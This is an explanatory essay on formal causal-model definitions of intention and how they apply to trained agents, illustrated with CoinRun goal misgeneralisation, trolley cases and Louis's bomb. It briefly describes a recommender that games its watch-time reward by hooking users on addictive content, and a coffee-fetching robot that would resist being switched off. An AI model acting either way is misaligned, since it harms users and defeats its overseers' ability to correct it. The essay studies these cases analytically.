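# Formal definitions of intention for artificial agents, and whether a trained system's intention differs from its designers'

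## Intention, objectives and causal models: the background

A formal definition of intention states in mathematical terms what it takes for an agent to act for the sake of an outcome. The two main definitions come from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted intention as one ingredient in judgements of moral responsibility, and Ward and colleagues reworked the idea to suit trained systems such as game-playing programs and chatbots. Computer scientists had already built formal models of agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, but Ward and colleagues point out that those models usually assume intention without explaining it. The newer definitions derive it from a model of what causes what and a measure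 of how good each result is for the agent.

One can usually find out about both by asking the person. But it is far from obvious what, if anything, counts as good for a program that learned its behaviour in training, and what we conclude about the program's intention may depend on the answer.

### An agent that ran past the coin

The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a single coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which an algorithm adjusts a program towards whatever behaviour earns more reward. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. Throughout training, the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the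 researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran quite skilfully to the end.

It seems easier to say what the designers intended than what the agent intended when it ran there. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded it for doing so. (This account of the designers is partly a fiction, though a harmless one, because the researchers set up the game to provoke this failure.) Part of the difficulty with the agent is that people use the phrase "the goal" in three different ways when they talk about trained systems.

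### Three things that "the goal" can mean

The *designers' intention* is what the people who built the system wanted it to bring about. The *specified objective* is the function they wrote to train it, either a reward function or a loss function, which scores errors. The *learned goal* is the outcome the trained system actually steers towards, so far as it has one.

The reward that designers specify can differ from what they want. Suppose a firm wants its viewers to find programmes they enjoy. Enjoyment is hard to measure, so the engineers reward the recommendation algorithm for watch-time. In an example that Ward and colleagues adapt, a viewer prefers either comedy or drama and will watch anything in the preferred genre, but will also watch anything addictive. The algorithm can then earn the maximum reward either by showing the preferred genre or by always showing addictive material, even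 though the firm wants it to do the first.

A trained system can learn a goal that differs from its specified objective even when that objective is exactly right. An owner might give her dog a biscuit whenever it comes to her call, which is exactly what she wants, but always happen to call from the kitchen. When she one day calls from the garden, the dog goes to the kitchen. Langosco and colleagues draw a comparison with evolution, which optimises for genetic fitness but has produced people who tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants.

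*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the two failures different names. *Specification gaming* occurs when the designers specify a flawed objective, as in the watch-time case. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system that received correct feedback in training competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. The coin agent is an example of goal misgeneralisation, since the specified objective matches the designers' intention and only the learned goal differs. The vocabulary in this literature can obscure the difference between what designers intend and what they specify. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", which is harmless when the reward matches what the designers want but would be badly wrong for the recommender.

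It is natural to speak of a goal here because the agent is competent. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view of its surroundings upside down, and it got stuck in one spot. Nobody would say that getting stuck was its goal, but an agent that dodges every enemy on its way to the wrong place does seem to have one. Even so, "goal" has a weak meaning in this work. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well in the given conditions, without further tuning. They do not require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it, and they accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use "agent" about as permissively, for anything that acts as if it were trying to push the world in some direction, including bacteria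 and football teams. So one can grant that the coin agent learned the goal of reaching the end of the level and still doubt that it intended to get there.

### The intention with which one acts

Philosophers distinguish three uses of the word "intention", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) introduces at the start. A person can intend to do something later, such as finish an essay by the end of the month. She can do something intentionally rather than by accident. And she can do one thing with the intention of bringing about another, such as typing in order to produce an introduction. The formal definitions are meant to capture this last use. In what follows, an agent's intention means the outcomes it chose its actions to bring about.

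Acting intentionally is not the same as acting with an intention, as an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows. A man paid to pump water into a house's cistern realises that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping. On the encyclopedia's account, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. He pumps to fill the cistern and, presumably, to earn his wage.

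In 1963, Donald Davidson explained the intention with which somebody acts in terms of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The mathematical definitions have much the same structure. They replace the attitude with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, and the belief with a causal model. Davidson later concluded that his account could not easily accommodate intentions for the future, where a person may not yet have done anything. That problem need not affect the question about the coin agent, because the agent had already acted.

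One action usually has many effects, and the agent need not have acted for the sake of all of them. Ward and colleagues imagine Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. The insurance money is his *end*. Burning the garage is his *means*, since he cannot make a claim without it. The loss of the car is a *side effect*, because he foresaw it but did not act for the sake of it. *Direct intention* covers both ends and means. On this usage, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to acquire the beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes.

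Whether an agent intends an effect does not depend on how sure the agent is that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who aims at a military target and knows that civilians will die. Both may be equally certain of killing the same number of people, yet only the terror bomber intends the deaths. Lawyers have a separate concept, *oblique intention*, for side effects that a person foresaw as practically certain. In a case that Ashton (2021) discusses, an owner bombs his own plane for the insurance, and the deaths on board are obliquely intended.

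The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers credit to Thomas Aquinas, sometimes permits a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end when it would forbid the same harm as a means to that end, provided that the good is proportionate to the harm. Applying it therefore requires knowing whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Criminal lawyers need the distinction because some offences depend on what the accused was trying to do. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, murder requires intent to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, while attempted murder requires intent to kill specifically.

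### A causal model with three variables

To say precisely what an agent was trying to achieve, we have to ask what would have happened, and what the agent would have preferred, if things had been different. Causal models make these questions computable. The simplest version of the coin game is enough to show how these models work.

Let X be the position of the coin, which lies either at the end of the level or on a ledge off to one side. Let D be the place the agent runs to, again the end or the ledge. Let U be the reward. Each variable that the agent does not itself choose gets a *structural equation*, a rule that fixes its value from the values of other things:

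- X = e
- U = 10 if D = X, and U = 0 otherwise

The letter e stands for whatever process in the game decides where the coin goes. It is a background factor, meaning that the agent doesn't control it and no equation determines it. A *setting*, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call a "context", assigns a value to every background factor. Here there are two settings, "end" and "ledge". Given the setting and the agent's choice, one can work out every remaining value in order, because no variable affects its own causes.

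D has no equation yet. The agent's *policy* supplies one. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does given what it observes, and in machine learning, training produces this rule. This agent can see the coin, so its policy assigns a destination to each position of the coin. Only four policies are possible: always running to the end, always running to the ledge, running to wherever the coin is, or running to wherever it is not. Once a policy is added as the equation for D, the variables and equations form a complete *structural causal model*.

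An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Replacing "X = e" with "X = ledge" corresponds roughly to what Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. Replacing the second equation with "U = 10" means the reward arrives wherever the agent runs. An intervention need not be possible in the actual game, as long as we can compute its consequences. The definitions of intention rely heavily on interventions that guarantee something the agent would otherwise have had to work for.

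A *counterfactual* is about a single episode, such as one where the coin lay on the ledge, the agent ran to the end, and it earned nothing. To find what the agent would have earned by running to the ledge, we keep the setting as it actually was, set D to "ledge" by hand, and solve the equations again. X is still "ledge" and D now matches it, so U is 10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would write this as [D ← ledge](U = 10).

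An agent usually has to choose without knowing the setting, so the model also needs probabilities. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of U over all settings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that after the move the coin is at the end half the time. Always running to the end then earns 10 in half the games and 0 in the rest, for an expected utility of 5, while running to the coin earns 10 every time. Modellers usually assume that an agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

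A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of the same structure. Circles mark *chance nodes* (here X), squares mark *decision nodes* (D), and diamonds mark *utility nodes* (U). An arrow runs from X to D because the agent sees the coin before it moves. Arrows into a decision, like this one, are called information links. Arrows also run from X and D to U because the reward depends on both. Adding the equations and probabilities to the diagram gives a *structural causal influence model*. Ward and colleagues consider only diagrams with a single decision, but these can also represent a game with several moves if the choice of a policy for the whole game is treated as one decision.

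Such a model can describe the world as the agent believes it is or as it actually is. Ward and colleagues call the first reading standard for questions of intention, but find the second more useful when an observer can see only the agent's behaviour. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from an "epistemic state", which combines a utility function with the agent's probabilities over equations and settings. The agent can therefore be unsure how the world works as well as where the coin is.

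Nothing so far determines which utility function belongs in the diamond. The equation above uses the designers' reward, but one could instead use a utility of 10 for reaching the end of the level and 0 otherwise, regardless of coins. The table gives each policy's expected utility under both functions.

| Policy | In training, on either utility | After the move, utility for the coin | After the move, utility for the end |
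|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the end regardless | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Run to the coin | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Run to the ledge regardless | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Run to wherever the coin is not | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In training, the top two policies tie, whichever utility one assumes. They differ only in what the agent would do if a coin were on the ledge, which never happened in training. Once the coin has moved, an agent that still runs to the end is mediocre at getting coins but perfect at reaching the end. An observer can therefore describe it as a poor maximiser of coins or a good maximiser of reaching the end, and the choice of description bears directly on what the agent intended.

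There are three answers to test. The first is that a system intends what its specified objective rewards, so the agent intended to get the coin but pursued it badly. The second is that the trained policy has its own intention, in this case to reach the end of the level. The third is that only the people behind the system intend anything, and that a utility function for the agent is just a convenient way to describe a machine.

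## Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition takes a causal model and a utility function and determines which outcomes an agent intended. It starts from the idea that people intend an outcome of an action if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Bob would not have burned down his garage if the fire had made no difference to the insurance money, but he would still have done so if it had made no difference to Alice's car. Taken literally, this idea gives the wrong answer in some fairly ordinary cases, and most of the definition's technical detail is there to handle them.

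In a book on multiagent systems, Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) repeats the remark and still describes a consensus definition as an open problem. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque proposed, roughly, that an agent intends a goal if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will achieve the goal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that this framework cannot represent utilities or what would have happened otherwise.

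### Hank and the trolley

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition grew out of psychology. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Hank can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Knowing this, he throws the switch. Most of us would say he did it to save the five, not to kill the one.

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues try to derive this judgement from an influence diagram. The diagram has a decision node for the switch, chance nodes for whom the trolley hits and who dies, and utility nodes that contribute 5 if the five live and −1 if the one dies. Throwing the switch also slightly lowers utility, because leaving it alone is the default.

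The first step is to find the policy that maximises Hank's expected utility, which is to throw the switch. The second is to find the "best foreseen outcome", the complete assignment of values with the highest product of utility and probability under that policy. In this outcome, the five live and the one dies. The last step is to remove nodes from the diagram and work out the best policy again. If removing a set of nodes changes the best policy, and removing any smaller set would not, then Hank intends the values that those nodes have in the foreseen outcome. Without the nodes for the five, he has nothing to gain and leaves the switch alone, so he intends to save them. He still throws the switch if the nodes for the one are removed, so that death is a side effect.

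Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds the talk of removing nodes a little ambiguous, since it is unclear what should happen to a variable when one of its causes is removed from the diagram. Later versions use the term *fixing* a node instead. An intention is then a minimal set of nodes such that fixing their values makes some other action at least as good as the one the agent chose. Fixing a node has much the same purpose as removing it, because either way Hank's choice no longer affects the node, so the node can't give him a reason to choose. But fixing, unlike removal, is an ordinary intervention.

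### How well the idea matches human judgement

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also asked whether ordinary people attribute intentions in this way. An observer cannot see Hank's utility function, so the full model infers it. The model starts with assumptions about what people tend to want, including that Hank is unlikely to want anyone dead. It then samples many possible utility functions, discards those under which throwing the switch was not his best option, and computes an intention from each of the rest.

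The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them stories in which Hank throws the switch. Each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, in 11 combinations that always had a single person on at least one track. Participants answered yes or no to three questions: whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill whoever was on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill whoever was on the main track. They also used a slider to rate whether they thought Hank valued all lives equally or only those of his loved ones.

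In every combination, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill. They were most likely to think he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a simpler version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

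The fit is very close, but it is limited evidence for the definition because all 11 stories have the same layout. The death on the side track does nothing to help the people on the main track, so Hank could intend it only if he wanted it for its own sake. Participants were therefore mostly judging what he wanted. The experiment did not test whether people think an agent intends a harm that serves as a means. For that, the researchers relied on earlier findings about a looped track, where the trolley stops only if it hits the one person.

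Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, reports larger experiments with the same approach. In one, 202 people judged 22 versions of the story, including versions in which the protagonist does nothing. In another, 198 people judged 16 versions in which one person stands on the main track, two or five stand on the side track, and a second switch could send the trolley on to an empty track. The second switch has a 0, 40, 90 or 100 per cent chance of being broken. Participants who thought that the protagonist did not intend to kill anyone also tended to think that he planned to throw the second switch, which makes sense because throwing only the first would send the trolley towards more people. People therefore seem to judge an intention by the whole plan, which is encouraging for applying the idea to a policy with many steps. But a death isn't the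 means to a rescue in this layout either.

### The epistemic state and the intended action

In 2018, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rebuilt the definition with structural causal models. They write the agent's epistemic state as a triple (Pr, K, **u**). K is the set of *causal settings* the agent considers possible, each of which pairs a causal model M with one setting s of the background factors. Pr gives the probability the agent assigned to each causal setting before acting. The function **u** assigns a number to each *world*, which is a list of values for all the variables other than the background factors.

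From these we can compute the expected utility of an action a:

EU(a) = Σ Pr(M, s) × **u**(the world that results if the agent does a in M, s)

The sum runs over all the causal settings in K.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define what it is to intend an action, as opposed to an outcome. In words, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to be better. Formally (this is their Definition 4.1), the agent did a, at least two actions were available, and

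EU(a) ≥ EU(a′) for every available action a′.

The definition counts an action as intended only if the agent could have done otherwise, which rules out an epileptic seizure. If someone acts with a gun to his head, his action can count as intended only if the modeller treats refusal as an available action.

The expected-utility requirement handles a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought of it agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, yet he surely did not run him over intentionally. The definition gives this result because Louis had no reason to think that the pedestrian was his uncle and, given what he believed, would have preferred to miss him.

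The definition handles a similar case from Davidson less cleanly. A climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the idea unnerves him so much that he accidentally lets go. Letting go may well have had the highest expected utility for him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that at that moment he had no alternative. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the formula, because the modeller had to know already that he had lost control in order to list his available actions.

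### Louis's bomb

The definition of an intended outcome is more elaborate, and another story about Louis shows why. His cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella, and Louis plants a bomb at their table. Louis gets 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and −200 if Louis goes to jail. He doesn't care what happens to Sibella.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't say how likely jail is. Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both diners, and planting it brings a 10 per cent chance of jail, while staying at home brings none. Planting the bomb then has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80, compared with 0 for staying at home.

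To test whether Louis intends Rufus's death, we suppose that Rufus will die whatever Louis does. Doing nothing is then worth 100, more than the 80 from planting the bomb, so Louis would not plant it. If we suppose instead that Sibella will die anyway, doing nothing is still worth 0 and Louis still plants the bomb. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, as one would expect.

Now suppose Louis wants them both dead and gets 50 units for each death. The bomb is still worth 80. If Rufus is going to die anyway, doing nothing is worth only 50, so Louis plants the bomb to kill Sibella. If Sibella is going to die anyway, he plants it to kill Rufus. If we tested one death at a time, we would have to conclude that he intended neither, which is absurd.

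The case is difficult because Louis has two reasons to plant the bomb, each sufficient on its own. A definition that failed here would fail often because, as Kleiman-Weiner points out, people usually have several reasons for what they do, whereas theorists of causation have to construct such cases with some care.

The remedy is to hold several variables fixed at once. The table shows how much doing nothing is worth to Louis in each case, compared with the 80 he expects from the bomb.

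| What we hold fixed, as if the bomb had gone off | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's death | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's death | 0 | 50 |
| Both deaths | 100 | 100 |

When Louis wants both dead, he loses his reason to plant the bomb only if we hold both deaths fixed, which raises the value of doing nothing to 100. We can therefore say that he intends to affect a variable if it belongs to some set of variables and holding the whole set fixed removes his reason to act.

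This condition alone is too broad. When Louis wants only Rufus dead, holding both deaths fixed also removes his reason to act, so a set that includes Sibella's death meets the condition even though fixing Rufus's death alone has the same effect. The definition therefore also requires the set to be *minimal*, which means that no smaller set within it has that effect. The set of both deaths is minimal when Louis wants both people dead, but not when he wants only one of them dead.

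These results do not depend on the chance of jail being 10 per cent. If it were 30 per cent, the bomb would be worth only 40, and for a Louis who wants both deaths, fixing either one alone would make doing nothing the better choice. Each death would then be a minimal set on its own, so he would still intend both.

In general terms, an agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if O is part of some set O′ that meets two conditions. If the variables in O′ were going to take the values that a would give them anyway, some alternative would be at least as good as a. And this would not be true of any smaller set within O′. Definition 4.4 puts these conditions as follows:

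- (a) EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′ with O′ as under a)
- (b) EU(a) > max EU(a′ with O* as under a), for every strict subset O* of O′

"a′ with O′ as under a" means that the agent does a′ but an intervention gives each variable in O′ the value it would have had under a, separately in each causal setting. The maximum is taken over the actions in the reference set REF(a), which never includes a itself. Louis's only alternative is to do nothing, so that is the only action in his reference set. If there are more alternatives, the modeller has to choose which to include, and the choice can change the answer.

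The definition also counts means as intended, because an intervention on one variable does not change the equations further down the chain. Suppose the model has a separate variable for the explosion. If the table were going to blow up anyway, Rufus would still die and Louis could stay at home. So Louis intends to affect the explosion as well as the death.

### The surgeon whose patient dies

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a patient with malignant lung cancer whose doctor believes that removing part of the lung is the only hope. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies.

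Suppose that the operation has a 70 per cent chance of success, that a cure is worth 100 to the surgeon, and that the effort of operating counts as −1 whatever the outcome. Without the operation the patient is certain to die, which counts as 0. Operating is then worth 69. Let O be the variable for whether the patient lives or dies. If O is held fixed as it would be under the operation, the patient recovers without surgery in the settings where surgery would have worked, and dies in the others. Doing nothing is then worth 70, more than operating, so the surgeon intends to affect O. That is correct, since she operated to make a difference to whether the patient lived. But O actually took the value of death, which she did not intend.

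A further definition, 4.8, therefore settles which value the agent intends. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if three conditions hold:

- (a) The agent intends to affect O by doing a.
- (b) The agent considers O = o a possible result of a. That is, a leads to O = o in at least one causal setting with a probability above zero.
- (c) No other possible result would be better. For every value o* that O could take as a result of a, EU(O = o) ≥ EU(O = o*).

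EU(O = o) is the agent's expected utility when an intervention sets O to o in every causal setting. For the surgeon, both cure and death satisfy (b), but only cure satisfies (c). She therefore intended to cure the patient, even though the patient died. In the bomb case, (c) makes no difference because Louis thinks death is the only possible result.

The definition allows an agent to intend an outcome that never occurs. Ashton counts this as a merit because the law punishes failed attempts, and because a machine that must avoid intending certain things has to be able to check its plans in advance. To intend an *action*, however, the agent must have performed it.

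Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also keep intention separate from their measure of blameworthiness. Someone who diverts a trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy, in their technical sense, for a death he did not intend, because he could easily have prevented it. An agent gets praise for a good outcome, however, only if it intended that outcome.

### Long shots and long calculations

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think their definition fits ordinary usage best when the agent can be fairly sure of the result. Under this definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5,000,000 intends to win $5,000,000, though it sounds much more natural to say that he hopes to. Likewise, if an operation has a 30 per cent chance of producing a complete remission, it would be a little odd to say that the doctor intends to cure her patient rather than that she hopes to.

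One could add a minimum probability to clause (b), but it is not obvious that one should. As Ashton notes, the law does not treat an attempt as less intentional because it is unlikely to succeed. A man who fires at his enemy from a great distance, expecting to miss, is still trying to kill him. An agent's low chance of success seems irrelevant to what it was trying to achieve. Perhaps "intends" sounds wrong in the lottery case because the word often suggests confidence or control.

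Intention can also be hard to compute under this definition. Establishing an intention requires finding a set of variables that takes away the agent's reason to act, then checking that no smaller set within it would do the same. A model with 30 variables has over a billion possible sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems. They do not see this as a serious problem, because an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes. If the set never needs more than k variables, computing time grows only as a polynomial of degree k in the size of the problem.

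### Is the best outcome the only one an agent intends?

Ashton accepts much of this framework but raises two objections. One concerns clause (c), under which an agent intends only the best of the possible results. He finds this quite extreme, since a result might be good enough without being the best. Under this clause, a recommendation algorithm that maximises watch-time would intend the longest session it considers possible, say nine hours, even if nearly all its reward comes from people who watch for forty minutes.

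Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner more or less concede the point. They write that when we speak of hopes, it may make sense to include every reasonably good outcome. For example, the ticket-holder might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and the doctor with a remission of ten years. They do not say how good an outcome must be to be included.

One could keep the clause and choose a coarser variable. If the model records only whether the remission lasts at least ten years, then "yes" is the best value and the doctor intends it. I think this is roughly how people talk about their aims. But the modeller must then know in advance which differences matter to the agent. That is easy enough for a doctor, but we may have little idea what threshold to use for a recommendation algorithm.

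### Utilities for impossible worlds

Ashton's other objection is to the utility function, which has to assign a number to every world, including worlds that could never occur. He returns to the man who bombs his own plane for the insurance. Suppose the bomb always explodes, the insurer always pays, and everyone on board always dies. The payout is worth 100 to the owner and the deaths −20, so planting the bomb is worth 80. If he doesn't plant it, he goes shopping, which is worth 1.

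To test whether the owner intends the payout, we hold the payout fixed and remove the bomb, so the insurer pays for a plane that never exploded. Ashton asks whether the owner should receive the utility from the payout in this impossible situation and, if so, whether the utility function implicitly contains causal information.

I think the best reply is that he should receive the 100 when the payout is held fixed. Shopping is then worth 101 to him, which beats the 80 from the bomb, so he intends the payout. Suppose instead that the money is worth something to him only if the plane has exploded. With the payout held fixed, shopping is worth only 1, and he still prefers the bomb. With the explosion held fixed, he has no reason to act, because the insurer pays without his help and he ends up with 81. A set containing both the payout and the explosion is not minimal, because the explosion is enough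 by itself. He would therefore intend to blow up the plane but not to get the money, which is the wrong way round for somebody who did it for the insurance.

The utility assigned to the impossible world is therefore necessary, because it represents that the owner wants the money and wants the explosion only because it brings the money. Assigning 100 to that world does not seem to put causal information into the utility function. If anything, a function that leaves out the 100 has the insurer's rules built into it.

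Such numbers also aren't hard to supply when utilities are additive, as they are for Louis and the plane owner. Once we know the value of each outcome separately, we can add these values to get the value of any combination, whether or not it could happen. Influence diagrams do this with their utility nodes, which is why Ashton thinks the 2015 version deals with utility more naturally.

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, partly explain what makes one of these numbers correct. They consider a person who ranks interventions by preference, including conditional ones such as "if the plane is insured, set the payout to yes; otherwise do nothing". They prove that if the ranking satisfies certain axioms, one can recover from it a causal model, a probability for each setting, and a utility for each complete assignment of values, such that the person prefers one intervention to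 another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. On this approach, the owner's utility for a payout without an explosion is reflected in how much he would like someone to give him the money without blowing up the plane.

This works only if the agent ranks every possible intervention, as the theorem assumes, and nobody has ever written out such a ranking. Some pairs of outcomes may also be so closely linked that an agent cannot imagine one without the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would merge such a pair into one variable, as they suggest for a version of the looped track, but the agent may then intend something that it would otherwise have counted as a side effect.

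### Where the utility function comes from

We can at least ask the plane owner hypothetical questions. Learning a program's preferences over such interventions seems much harder if the program only ever chooses moves in a video game.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge a general version of this problem. They write that agents do not "have" complete probability measures and utility functions, and that constructing them takes real computational effort. They are also unsure whether maximising expected utility is the right rule, and suggest trying others, such as choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. This matters for trained systems, which often fall short of the best available policy, because under Definition 4.1 an agent that knowingly picks an inferior action does not intend that action.

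With people, we can usually fill the gap from general knowledge of human beings. The 2015 model needed a prior probability that Hank wanted the people on a given track dead, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set it at 5 per cent. Everybody knows that this probability should be low, even if the exact figure is debatable. We have no comparable knowledge about what the agent in CoinRun wants, or whether it wants anything.

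One natural choice for the agent's utility function is the reward function. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), if designers directly reward an agent for one outcome over others, it is plausible to say that the agent desires that outcome. If we use the CoinRun reward, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that in training the agent ran to the end of the level in order to get the coin. If we instead use a utility for reaching the end, it implies that the agent ran there in order to reach the end. The definition takes the utility function as given, so it doesn't determine which of the two to use.

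## Ward and colleagues' definition in causal influence diagrams

Ward and colleagues keep the central idea of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason to act, but they change what the guarantee covers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold a whole variable fixed, such as whether the patient lives, and then need a separate rule to identify the value the agent intended. Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome in some settings and leave it open in others, so one test can identify both the variable and the intended value. They reach the full definition through two simpler versions.

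### One outcome, then several

The simplest version of the definition covers a single outcome. An agent that does a intends to cause the outcome if some other action a′ would be just as good for the agent, supposing a′ were certain to cause it too. For example, suppose Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, not watering them would be just as good for her, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

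Because the guarantee is for a particular result, this version can separate a good result from a bad one. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon much like the lung surgeon. If the patient were certain to survive without surgery, the robot would have no reason to operate, so it intends survival. It does not intend the patient's death, because guaranteeing that the patient would die without surgery makes not operating no better than before.

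The next version allows for several reasons at once, as the 2018 definition did for Louis's bomb. Suppose Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her, and likes the tax deduction. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about. Each of the three benefits is worth 10 to her and the donation costs 15, so donating is worth 15 overall and keeping the money is worth 0. If one benefit were certain to come anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 10 and she would still donate, so under the simplest version she would intend none of the three. If two were certain, keeping the money would be worth 20, so she would not donate. Each pair of benefits is therefore a minimal set, and because every benefit belongs to a pair, Alice intends all three. Being on the mailing list adds nothing to any pair, so she does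 not intend it.

The simplest version fails when the agent has more reasons than it needs to act, as Louis did when he wanted both diners dead. Ward and colleagues introduce the donation case by saying that no single benefit would be enough to make her donate, but that isn't quite the source of the difficulty. If the donation cost 25, no single benefit would be enough either, yet the simplest version would work, because donating would be worth only 5, while keeping the money would be worth 10 if any one benefit were guaranteed.

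### Outcomes in particular settings

The last refinement, which is new, lets an agent's intention vary with the circumstances. For example, a spy in the enemy's navy might know where the minefields are and send signals to lead submarines into them. She intends a submarine to go east if the mines are to the east, and west if they are to the west.

Sometimes her signal does not arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then runs into the mines, she gets the outcome she wanted, but she did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever signal she had sent. Ward and colleagues conclude that an agent intends an outcome *in a setting*, and that both the set of outcomes and the set of settings must be minimal.

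To make this precise they define a *contextual intervention*. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's equation everywhere. A contextual intervention comes with a list of settings and replaces the equation only in those:

- Y = the guaranteed value, if the setting is on the list
- Y = whatever its usual equation gives, if the setting is not on the list

For example, we might guarantee that the submarine goes to the minefield when the mines lie to the east, and let the usual causes determine its course when they lie to the west. The guarantee gives the agent no extra information, so its policies still depend only on what it could observe in the original model.

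Definition 6, which Ward and colleagues call *subjective intention*, uses these interventions to compare policies. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting s if three conditions hold:

- (1) O is part of some set of variables Y. Each variable in Y has its own list of settings, and s is on the list of every variable in O.
- (2) For at least one policy π′ in the reference set, EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y as under π in the listed settings).
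- (3) No smaller set of variables, and no shorter lists of settings drawn from these, would satisfy the inequality in (2).

The left side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from π, the policy it follows. The right side is the utility it would expect from another policy if certain results of π were guaranteed. If guaranteeing those results makes the other policy at least as good, they account for π's advantage over it. Each variable needs its own list of settings because an agent may care about one result in some settings and a different result in others. The intention is called "subjective" because the model represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

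### The recommender with numbers

The recommendation algorithm described earlier earns reward for watch-time. Suppose 40 per cent of its users prefer comedy, 40 per cent prefer drama, and 20 per cent fall asleep with the app running, which the system logs as watching. (These proportions are illustrative. Ward and colleagues split the users evenly between comedy and drama, and mention sleepers without saying how common they are.) The utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The system always shows addictive content, which everybody watches, and the only policy in the reference set is to show comedy to everyone.

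| User | Probability | Always addictive | Always comedy | Always comedy, with "watch" guaranteed for drama lovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers comedy | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers drama | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Falls asleep | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Showing comedy earns less only because drama lovers switch off. If they were certain to watch, the two policies would be equally good. The list containing only the drama setting therefore satisfies the inequality, and it is minimal because the empty list leaves comedy at 0.6. So the system intends drama lovers to watch.

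The system does not intend sleepers to watch. Guaranteeing only that they watch changes nothing, since they "watch" under either policy, and adding them to a list that includes drama lovers makes it longer than necessary. The system also does not intend comedy lovers to watch, but only because the comparison is with comedy. If "always drama" were also in the reference set, guaranteeing that comedy lovers watch would be enough to make that policy as good as the addictive one, and the system would intend them to watch too.

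The reference set must leave out any policy that does equally well. The helpful policy, which gives each viewer their preferred genre, earns 1 without any guarantee. If we included it, the empty set would satisfy the inequality, so no larger set could be minimal and the system would intend nothing.

A system that followed the helpful policy would intend the same outcome as the addictive one, namely that drama lovers watch. Distinguishing the two systems requires another variable in the diagram, such as whether the viewer gets hooked. The addictive system would then intend to hook drama lovers as a means of getting them to watch.

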